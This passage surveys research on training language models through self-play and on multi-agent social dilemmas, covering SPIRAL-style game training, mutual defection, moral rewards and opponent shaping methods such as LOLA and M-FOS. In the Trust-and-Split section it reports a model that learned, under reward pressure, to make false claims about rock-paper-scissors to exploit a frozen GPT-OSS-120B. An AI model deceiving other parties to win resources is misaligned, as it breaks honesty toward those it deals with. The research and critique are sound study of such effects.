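Policy-gradient self-play need not reach an equilibrium. The rock-paper-scissors player in the previous section jumped from one pure move to the next, but small, smooth updates can cycle too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both show heads half the time. Let x and y be the amounts by which their probabilities of heads exceed one half. The matching player's expected payoff is 4xy, and the other player's is −4xy. With step size η, one gradient update for each player gives

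x′ = x + 4ηy and y′ = y − 4ηx, so x′² + y′² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

Each update moves the players around the equilibrium and further away from it. With a learning rate η of 0.025, their distance from equilibrium doubles in about 140 updates. *GARIP* (2026) reports the same outward spiral for plain gradient self-play in rock-paper-scissors.

The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that convergence proofs exist for self-play in zero-sum games where players see everything, such as chess. With hidden information, as in poker, self-play can oscillate and produce policies that are easy to exploit. Fictitious play avoids this by training each new policy against the average of the opponent's past policies. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that the exploitability of the resulting average policy goes to zero. Adding a suitable penalty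 to the policy gradient can also bring the policy close to equilibrium. Liu and colleagues set both of their KL penalties to zero, so they cannot rely on the result for penalties.

An agent's win rate against recent versions of itself cannot reveal such cycling, so researchers also need to test it against outside opponents, and the result depends on which opponents they choose. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares agents trained with several algorithms on a card game with hidden cards. Training more often against fixed outside opponents produced the best agent against a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, but one of the weakest against the other trained agents.

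### Self-play on three text games

Before SPIRAL, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on a word game between an attacker and a defender. It collected games from a frozen copy of the model and updated the model afterwards, because generating new games for every update took too much computation. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues generate games with the current model throughout training. The games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade five resources that they value differently. A run lasts 400 steps with 128 samples per step, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs for Qwen3-4B-Base.

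Qwen3-4B-Base has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The table gives its percentage win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash before and after training on all three games. The last three games in the table were not used in training.

| | Random moves | Base model | After self-play | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.5 | 17.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 31.3 | 21.5 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
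| Simple Negotiation | 8.2 | 15.6 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| Snake | – | 7.8 | 31.6 | 25.2 |
| Pig Dice | – | 0.2 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Truth and Deception | – | 49.6 | 84.0 | 75.5 |

The base model did worse than random play in two games, probably because many of its moves were illegal or unreadable. Self-play games lasted an average of 1.69 moves at step 0 and 9.55 by step 400, and nobody can win tic-tac-toe before the fifth move. Much of the improvement over the base model may therefore come from learning to make valid moves. An instruction-tuned model without this game training averaged 57.6 per cent over the six games, compared with 59.5 per cent for the self-play model.

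Liu and colleagues argue that each game teaches a skill that carries over to similar games. In matches between models trained on one game each, the poker model won 91.7 per cent of its Pig Dice games, a result they attribute to probabilistic reasoning. Against Gemini, however, the model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no probability, won 97.6 per cent of its Pig Dice games, nearly as many as the poker model's 98.8 per cent.

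Results on larger versions of the training games are better evidence of playing skill. Self-play raised the win rate from 5.5 to 27.3 per cent on a five-by-five tic-tac-toe board, and from 21.9 to 50.1 per cent in five-card Kuhn poker. Liu and colleagues also trained the base model to imitate 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B, which should teach valid moves as well. That model won only 17.8 per cent of the tic-tac-toe games and 28.6 per cent of the poker games.

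### From games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight reasoning tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one across many academic subjects. The scores below are averages in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
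| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The Qwen3-4B-Base result varied by only about half a point across three random seeds. The base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason gained 2.0 and 1.4. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained about one point on the mean of its eight scores, although the paper's printed averages imply 1.8. Game training seems to help most when a model has had little training beyond learning to predict text.

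Self-play improved reasoning more than training against fixed opponents did. With Kuhn poker as the only game, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's reasoning score to 43.4, while training against Gemini left it at 33.4 and training against Mistral Small 3 lowered it to 29.6. The Gemini-trained model had learned to beat Gemini, so better play alone does not improve reasoning. However, the comparison does not show that self-play teaches deeper strategy, because early losses to Gemini also gave the model very little training signal.

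To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues point to three patterns in the models' written reasoning: case-by-case analysis, which goes through the possibilities one at a time; expected-value calculation, which weighs outcomes by their probabilities; and pattern recognition, which looks for regularities. They gave GPT-4.1 samples of reasoning from 290 Kuhn poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems, and asked it to find recurring patterns without giving it a list to choose from. GPT-4.1 then classified all the texts, and the researchers spot-checked its labels.

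| Pattern | Share of game texts (%) | Share of mathematics texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72 | 71 |
| Expected-value calculation | 78 | 28 |
| Pattern recognition | 35 | 45 |

The similar frequencies in the first row do not show that a habit moved from one subject to the other, although Liu and colleagues interpret them as near-perfect transfer. Mathematics training before the experiment could have taught the model to split problems into cases. One of their prompts also asked GPT-4.1 to explain why certain patterns transfer well, which assumes that they do. In their worked example, on rounding times to the nearest power of ten, they mark all three of the final model's answers as correct, but two of them, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not powers of ten.

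### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Feng and colleagues tried to increase transfer with the two GPT-4 scores described in the previous section. One scales the advantage by how abstract the reasoning is, and the other adds a bonus if the reasoning develops over the turns. For abstraction, GPT-4 gives a high score to computing an expected payoff and a low score to a rule such as "King beats Queen".

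Stratagem trains Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games and reruns SPIRAL for comparison. The mean score over nine tests, including one in programming, was 36.9 for the base model, 41.9 for SPIRAL and 47.2 for Stratagem. Some of the largest gains come from very small tests. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions, SPIRAL scored 10 per cent and Stratagem 20, a difference of three questions. The rerun of SPIRAL scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, below the base model's 50, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported that SPIRAL raised the score from 42.4 to 61.6. Stratagem won more often than SPIRAL in three unseen games, but each result is based on ten matches.

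Feng and colleagues also tried five weights for the bonus. Their main results use the weight that did best on most of the same tests, which favours their method. Removing the bonus lowered eight of the nine scores. They did not test the bonus without the abstraction score. Even a reliable gain would be weaker evidence of transfer from games, because GPT-4 directly rewards the kind of reasoning that mathematics tests require.

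### More games

A model that trains on a small set of games can stop learning from them. Two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and when every game is a draw, the results no longer separate good moves from bad ones. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the draw rate on SPIRAL's games rose from 7–13 per cent early in training to 25–31 per cent at the end.

In one study, GPT-5 wrote the rules of new games inside fixed templates, whose own code assigned the rewards and kept hidden information hidden. Qwen3-32B then wrote a second version of each game from the same description, and a program compared the two by replaying them with the same random seeds and moves. The checks caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted in known games, but only this comparison caught a reversed winner. The process produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three make 336 variants.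 In one, a player who completes a square of marks loses, and in another, the hand closest to a target sum wins.

The model first learns to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning and moves in these games, and then trains by playing against itself. For self-play, Li and colleagues replace SPIRAL's role baseline because each variant comes up too rarely for a reliable running average. Their baseline combines current results with a prediction based on similar variants and an estimate of the position's value. The scores are average percentages over 13 reasoning tests.

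| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Imitation, moves without reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Imitation, non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, new games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| New games, then self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

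Training on a wider variety of games raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, using the same number of game records. Self-play on the new games with SPIRAL's role baseline reached only 62.7, so the new baseline accounts for most of that model's improvement in the last row. The self-play gain of 0.3 points for GLM-4-9B is too small to mean much.

### Does game skill become general reasoning?

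These experiments show that training on games can raise reasoning scores, but not that skill at the games causes the rise. A base model could also gain by learning to put its answer where the grading program looks for it. Li and colleagues' run without reasoning does not rule this out, because it taught models to skip their reasoning as well as to use the format. Nearly all the resulting answers began with the final choice. None of the three studies reports a cleaner control that rewards only valid formatting. In Liu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the test of many academic subjects rose from 47.2 to 58.5. Tic-tac-toe and poker teach almost none of the facts in that test, so the model probably learned to make better use of what it already knew.

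Longer answers are a less likely explanation for the gains on mathematics tests. In SPIRAL's self-play games, the model's reasoning shortened from 4,061 tokens per move at the start of training to 2,032 at step 400. Liu and colleagues do not report answer lengths for the mathematics tests, where the model might have scored higher simply because it learned to finish its answers.

Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 it reached with SPIRAL's self-play on games. Adding self-play after the mathematics training raised the average to about 48, but no comparison run received the same amount of extra mathematics training, so the gain could come from further training of any kind.

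In the most informative control, Li and colleagues trained models on non-game problems with the same teacher and the same amount of text. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.8 after this training, about the same as the 60.6 it scored after training on SPIRAL's games. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. Compared with the non-game problems, the new games produced scores 1.7 to 3.3 points higher on three models and 5.8 points lower on Mistral-Nemo. Their advantage on Qwen3-4B-Base is largest in mathematics, and many of the new games require arithmetic to score a hand or a set of goods. Some of what models learn from a game may carry over to other tasks, but the evidence that they learn a general reasoning skill from competition is weak.

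### No gain from cooperation

A zero-sum game offers no gain from cooperation, so these results are poor evidence of how a model would behave where cooperation is rewarded. Even trading is purely competitive here because of the scoring rule. In Simple Negotiation, the player whose goods gain more in value wins, so a trade worth five points to each side doesn't change who is ahead. Negotiation can also be scored in other ways. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained models on the same item-division task under cooperative, partly competitive and strictly competitive scoring.

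Yuan and colleagues also train on the cooperative game Hanabi, but its players share rewards and so have no reason to exploit each other. Players in social dilemmas do have a reason to, and a strategy that can't be exploited can still do badly, such as always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

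## Why self-interested training ends in mutual defection

The simplest way to train two agents in a social dilemma is independent learning. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own expected return and treats the other agent as part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner. Its update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + η × (gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with respect to θ₁),

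where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters, V₁ is the first agent's expected return and η is the step size. The other agent does the same with its own return. The gradient measures how V₁ changes if θ₁ moves and θ₂ stays where it is. It leaves out the fact that the other agent will also learn from the games they play.

### The argument step by step

The argument that this leads to mutual defection has three premises:

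1. Each learner treats the other's policy as fixed, so cooperating can only pay through what that policy does later in the same game. Any effect on what the other agent learns doesn't count.
2. Defecting pays more in the current round. With the usual payoffs, it earns 2 points more against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector.
3. Cooperating therefore pays only if the other's policy already reacts, by cooperating more often after cooperation than after defection.

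A rough calculation shows how strong the reaction has to be. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time on average, and the learner's own moves don't depend on what happened before. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the learner an average of 1.5 points in the current round. In the next round, the other agent's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player who cooperates and 4 to a player who defects, or 3.5 on average. If the other agent cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, cooperating raises the return when

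δ × 3.5 × (p − q) > 1.5.

At δ = 0.9, the difference p − q must be at least 0.48. For example, the other agent could cooperate 74 per cent of the time after cooperation and 26 per cent after defection. Two agents that start by playing at random have a difference of about zero, so the update makes both of them defect more.

Reciprocity is unlikely to develop during training. A reciprocating agent has to cooperate after the other agent cooperates, and this loses points unless the other already reacts to what it does. Once both agents always defect, an agent that cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and gains nothing later.

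Released language models don't start out playing at random. In Affonso's tests, p − q was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.01 for GPT-5 Nano. If the argument holds, a model that starts like GPT-5 Nano should learn to defect, but one that already reciprocates as strongly as Claude Opus 4.6 might not.

### Cooperative equilibria and where learning ends up

Repeated games also have cooperative equilibria, and two naive learners that started in one would have no reason to leave. The argument for mutual defection concerns which equilibrium learners reach when they start somewhere else.

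Foerster and colleagues tested this in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player scored −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up averaging −1.98. The average was the same when the learners used exact gradients, so noise from sampling games can't explain the result. Backward induction can't explain it either, because the game has no last round. Larger neural networks behaved similarly in a game of collecting coloured coins. Naive learners picked up coins of both colours, although taking a coin of the other agent's colour earned 1 point and reduced the other agent's score by 2.

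Self-interested learners do sometimes end up cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) simulated learners that try a slightly altered strategy and keep it if their own payoff rises. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. From random starting strategies, about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection. Cooperation became more common when the other player gained more for each point the cooperator lost. When both learners started by always defecting, they never moved away from mutual defection, however large that gain was.

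*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that some self-interested learners do move from defection to cooperation. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each move after each outcome of the previous round. Both players share one table and usually choose the move with the higher estimate. If the initial estimates for cooperation are suitably high, repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting until both players switch to cooperating. They eventually settle on Pavlov, a strategy of cooperating if both players made the same move in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

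This works because the other player is a copy of the learner. Without random exploration, two players that share a table and start from mutual defection always make the same move, so the learner only compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to a small amount of exploration. They also find that when both players move completely at random, always defecting is the only stable policy, as expected from the argument above for opponents that don't react.

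The proof has little bearing on the language-model experiments. Two copies of a language model share parameters but sample their moves separately, so one copy often defects while the other cooperates, and training then rewards the defection. At the usual payoffs, Pavlov also requires a discount factor above (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which is impossible.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google found another exception in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They trained small sequence models, not language models, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each learner maximised only its own reward. It played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which it faced. The learners ended up cooperating. When they trained only against each other, or were told who their opponent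 was, they ended up in mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues explain that a learner facing unknown opponents has to work out during the game how the other player responds, and adapt. Its policy therefore already reacts to how the other player behaves, which is necessary for cooperation to be worthwhile. Variety among opponents seems to matter more than their number, since the buffer of earlier versions of the agent that Piche and colleagues used did not prevent defection on its own.

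### Three dilemmas for language models

Language models learn some cooperative habits from human text, so Piche and colleagues tested whether they also end up defecting. The tests used three games of ten rounds each. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the prompt labels the moves A and B and never names the game, to keep models from repeating text about it from their training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. The players value at least one type differently. In the third game, Trust-and-Split, the players have hidden rock-paper-scissors hands and exchange messages. After each round, the program reveals the hands and proposals, so a player can detect a lie and respond to it later.

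Both games use the same split rule. If there are n items and players A and B ask for a and b of them, player A receives

n × a / max(n, a + b).

Players get what they ask for if there is enough, and otherwise share the items in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten coins, worth 10 points each to Alice and 1 point each to Bob:

| Alice asks for | Bob asks for | Coins (Alice, Bob) | Points (Alice, Bob) |
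|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | 50, 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.7, 3.3 | 66.7, 3.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10, 0 | 100, 0 |

Asking for all ten coins earns a player the most points in the current round, whatever the other player asks for. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so two players who always ask for everything each average (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 points a round, while two who let whoever has the winning hand take all the coins each average 50.

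Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters through self-play, using GRPO with the shared-seed baseline. Each player's reward was its own payoff. All the models ended up earning about the greedy payoff in all three games.

The models reached greedy play in different ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models started those games with low rewards and went straight to greedy play, so they had no successful cooperation for training to remove.

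In Split No-Comm, the trained models asked for the maximum of every item, even items worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. Messages can't change the result when both players ask for everything, so this honesty is not a sign of cooperation.

Piche and colleagues also ran three seeds in which the opponents included older versions of the model. Average rewards were 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma (compared with 1 for purely greedy play), 83.5 in Split No-Comm (compared with 82.5) and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split (compared with 27.5). The results are consistent across model families, but they come from small models and two-player games. Piche and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour can depend on the format in which the prompt asks for a move.

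### Training against a frozen opponent

An independent learner treats the other player as fixed, which is a mistake when that player is also learning. When the other player is frozen, the assumption is correct, and the learner can find and exploit its weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in Trust-and-Split against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort.

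The smaller model did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its reward kept rising while its opponent's fell. These results are averages over three seeds.

The learner sometimes misstated which hand wins. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and said GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In one recorded game, it worked out the split in its written reasoning without questioning whether the claim was true. The reward had no term for lying, but false claims earned more coins from this opponent. In self-play, they would have earned nothing against a partner that always asked for everything.

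A similar run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced the same pattern after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues used only one seed because the run cost about $300 in model access fees and there were limits on how fast they could query the model.

Both opponents are 2025 models, and neither was trained for this game. The experiments show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to exploit a much larger model that stays fixed over thousands of games. They do not show how well the larger models would play if they reasoned more, or whether newer models would accept a false statement about rock-paper-scissors.

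What the learner learns depends on its opponent. Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to train an agent to reciprocate, then froze it. When a learner received the same self-interested training against this agent, it learned to cooperate. This supports the argument's third premise, that a self-interested learner cooperates if its opponent's policy already makes cooperation more rewarding than defection.

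### Rewarding the sum of both payoffs

Another approach is to change the reward. Piche and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives each player the following rewards:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. But because this is true even against a defector, the agent has no reason to learn to protect itself.

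The results in Trust-and-Split show both effects. These are average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over eight seeds:

| Pairing | Agent trained on the sum | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on the sum | 49.9 each | – |
| Two selfish agents | – | 27.5 each |
| One of each | 17.5 | 50.6 |

Agents trained on the sum come close to the maximum of 50 with each other, but they average 17.5 against selfish agents, which is less than selfish agents get against each other. An agent that always asked for all ten coins with the winning hand would average at least 25, even if it gave away every coin with the losing hand. The cooperators therefore sometimes asked for too little even when the coins were worth more to them.

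The four average scores have the same order as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent averages 50.6 points against a cooperator and 27.5 against another selfish agent, while a cooperator averages 49.9 and 17.5 against the same opponents. A developer who cares only about their own agent's points would do better with a selfish agent, whichever kind the other developer chose, although the advantage against a cooperator is only 0.7 points. Changing the reward therefore solves the problem only if someone can change it for both agents.

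### Rule-based and utilitarian rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) based rewards on two traditions in moral philosophy. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism judges it by its effect on everyone's welfare. Their deontological rule was not to defect against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. They trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model, on an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5.

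Let r be the model's own payoff in a round, s the other player's payoff and ξ a penalty, which they set to 3. An unreadable or illegal move always gets −6. For legal moves, the rewards are:

| Type of reward | Reward for the round | Move that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | r | Defect |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting after the other cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate after cooperation, either move after defection |
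| Utilitarian | r + s | Cooperate |
| Selfish and deontological | r − ξ for defecting after the other cooperated, otherwise r | Copy the other's previous move |

The combined reward favours copying the other player's last move because, at these payoffs, defecting always earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating. The penalty of 3 for defecting after the other player has cooperated outweighs that gain, and no penalty applies after the other player has defected. Any penalty ξ above 1 would have the same effect.

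Each model trained for 1,000 short episodes, either against tit-for-tat or against another learning model. The prompt gave the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and asked for the move that would achieve the highest score.

Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect. Tennant and colleagues call this a classic Nash equilibrium, but at these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is the best response whenever δ is at least 1/3. The model probably defected because they rewarded each move only for its own round, so its training did not account for the later losses that defecting causes. The experiment therefore resembles a series of one-shot games more than training on whole games, and it does not test whether selfish learners can discover the value of reciprocity.

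The moral rewards mostly had the intended effect. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian model reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. The model with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often overall, but like the deontological model, it avoided defecting against cooperators. When two models learned at the same time, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

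Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation increased after the switch but stayed below the level that models reached with 1,000 episodes of moral reward. In later tests, however, the two groups played similarly. They call the change after the switch unlearning, meaning a change in the model's priorities rather than a loss of knowledge.

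### Does the model learn the principle?

The next test was whether the models would apply the same principle to other games. Tennant and colleagues used four games with two moves each and replaced the move labels from training with new ones. The opponent played at random. The games were:

- Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is best for both players but cooperating alone is risky.
- Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.
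- Bach or Stravinsky, another name for the Battle of the Sexes.
- Defective Coordination, where the players sometimes have to defect to get the highest total payoff.

A player's moral regret is the highest moral reward it could have earned minus the moral reward it did earn. The deontological models had very low regret by their own standard in every game. They almost never defected against a cooperator and mostly defected after a defection.

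The utilitarian models did less well, particularly in Defective Coordination. They cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs or the opponent's last move. They seem to have learned to always cooperate rather than to maximise the total payoff. Both rules lead to the same moves in the prisoner's dilemma, so training on that game could not teach the models to tell them apart.

Other tests also suggest the learning was shallow. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the models' behaviour changed, because they had tied a fixed meaning to each label. The models also tended to repeat their pattern of play in response to unrelated prompts that offered the same labels but no payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game.

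*MoralReason* (2025) later used reinforcement learning to shift models towards utilitarian or deontological answers on written moral dilemmas. The shift carried over to dilemmas outside the training data, though training for virtue ethics worked less well. Written dilemmas have no second player, so they can't test whether the model's principles make it exploitable.

### What each reward assumes about the other player

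A selfish reward depends only on the agent's own payoff. An agent that learns independently from this reward gets good results against a player whose policy is fixed, but if the other player is also learning, both often end up defecting.

A utilitarian reward, which sums both players' payoffs, requires the other player's payoff as well as the agent's own. The game program computes both during training, but an agent in a real negotiation usually has access only to its own, and the other side may gain by misreporting its payoff. The reward also works best when the other player is cooperative, because an agent trained on it keeps giving to players who give nothing back.

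Tennant and colleagues note that a deontological reward needs only the other player's previous move, which is usually easier to observe. But someone has to decide in advance which moves count as cooperation. This is easy with two labelled moves but harder in Trust-and-Split, where a player can tell the truth and still ask for all the coins. Their rule also gives no reward for defecting against a defector, so it doesn't train the agent to protect itself. Adding the agent's own payoff to the reward fixes this in the prisoner's dilemma.

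Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to build this protection into the reward. Their reward is the agent's own payoff minus penalties for losing points to hostile scripted players, for harmful coordination with a partner and for making others worse off. In an eight-round prisoner's dilemma, imitating example strategies lowered their measure of how much the hostile players gained from Qwen 3.5-4B from 5.0 to about 3.1, and training with this reward then lowered it to 1.25.

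It is unclear how much of the remaining fall came from the penalties. Arumugam and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels any penalty that is the same for every game in a group. They say they avoid this by calculating a separate penalty for each game, but the algorithm they print subtracts one shared penalty from all of them. The measure also covers only the hostile strategies they chose, so an opponent using a different strategy might still exploit a model with a low score.

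McAvoy and colleagues pair a selfish learner with one that tries both to raise the players' total payoff and to bring their payoffs closer together. The second learner mostly pursues the first goal when the payoffs are close and the second when they are far apart. Starting from mutual defection, it first begins to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff. It then finds ways to cooperate conditionally that make cooperation the better choice for the selfish learner too. Most runs end in mutual cooperation.

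The method still assumes that the learner can calculate both payoffs and that the other player will adapt. McAvoy and colleagues also simulated populations in which players could switch to whichever learning rule had earned more. Selfish learning won when players switched rules about as often as they changed strategies. When they switched rules less often, strategies had time to adapt, and learners that aimed for fairness and a higher total payoff could replace the selfish ones.

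## Influencing how another agent learns

Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another learning agent changes its policy. The other agent updates its parameters between games, so the shaper can give up points in one game to steer the next update in a useful direction. A fixed opponent has no updates to steer, so a learner can only exploit it as it is. When Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, the small model could only find weaknesses that the larger model already had.

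Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, separated the two effects in the prisoner's dilemma, using small neural networks instead of language models. Their shaper played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner, and both changed their policies after every match. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the shaper in 16.4 per cent. When the shaper instead played its final policy, fixed, from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. The final policy benefits from a cooperative opponent, but the earlier policy changes were needed to make the opponent cooperate.

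### Looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping in 2017 with a method called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA agent tries to raise its return after the other agent has taken one naive learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

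Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the other agent's parameters, and α is the size of its step. If the step is small,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The second part is positive when the other agent's step happens to help the first agent. The step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can influence it. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + η[∇₁V₁ + α(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

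The term ∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in the other agent's policy would help the first agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's parameters alter the direction of the other agent's learning. Foerster and colleagues ignore that ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores that dependence because its more stable version of the method requires it.

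If the LOLA agent cooperates with probability p after the other agent cooperates and q after the other agent defects, then by the rough calculation in the previous section, the other agent changes its own return by 3.5δ(p − q) − 1.5 points when it cooperates instead of defecting. At δ = 0.9, this is −1.5 if p and q are equal and about +0.08 if p is higher by 0.5. The LOLA agent therefore turns the other agent's next update from defection towards cooperation by becoming more reciprocal. The term that LOLA adds to the naive update credits the agent for this effect.

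In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, two LOLA agents playing each other mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged a reward of −1.06, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the −2 for mutual defection.

LOLA is impractical for language models. It requires the other agent's payoffs and parameters, which a competitor would not hand over. Foerster and colleagues also tried inferring the other agent's policy from its moves. In their coin game, agents that did this picked up coins of their own colour about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for agents that could read each other's parameters. LOLA also needs the product of a vector and the matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂, which has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent, or 4 × 10¹⁸ entries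 for two models with 2 billion parameters each. A program can compute this product without storing the matrix, but estimates of it from sampled games are very noisy.

LOLA also looks only one update ahead, and it assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) tested such a pair in repeated Chicken, where two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight, and each loses 100 points if they crash. LOLA tends to go straight early on because most learners respond by swerving. When both agents did this, they averaged −85.96.

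### Shaping as one long game

M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, avoids second derivatives by treating the other agent's learning as part of a longer game, in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. After each episode, the other agent updates its policy, and the shaper (the agent trying to influence it) chooses its own policy for the next episode. The shaper's reward is the sum of its returns over 100 episodes, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find policies that give up reward early to gain more later. M-FOS needs no formula for how the other agent learns, although in the two-move games the shaper does see the other agent's current policy.

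These are average payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma, on the same scale as before:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS exploited LOLA only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm. When Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO instead, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02. The table gives the better of the two methods' results for each pairing.

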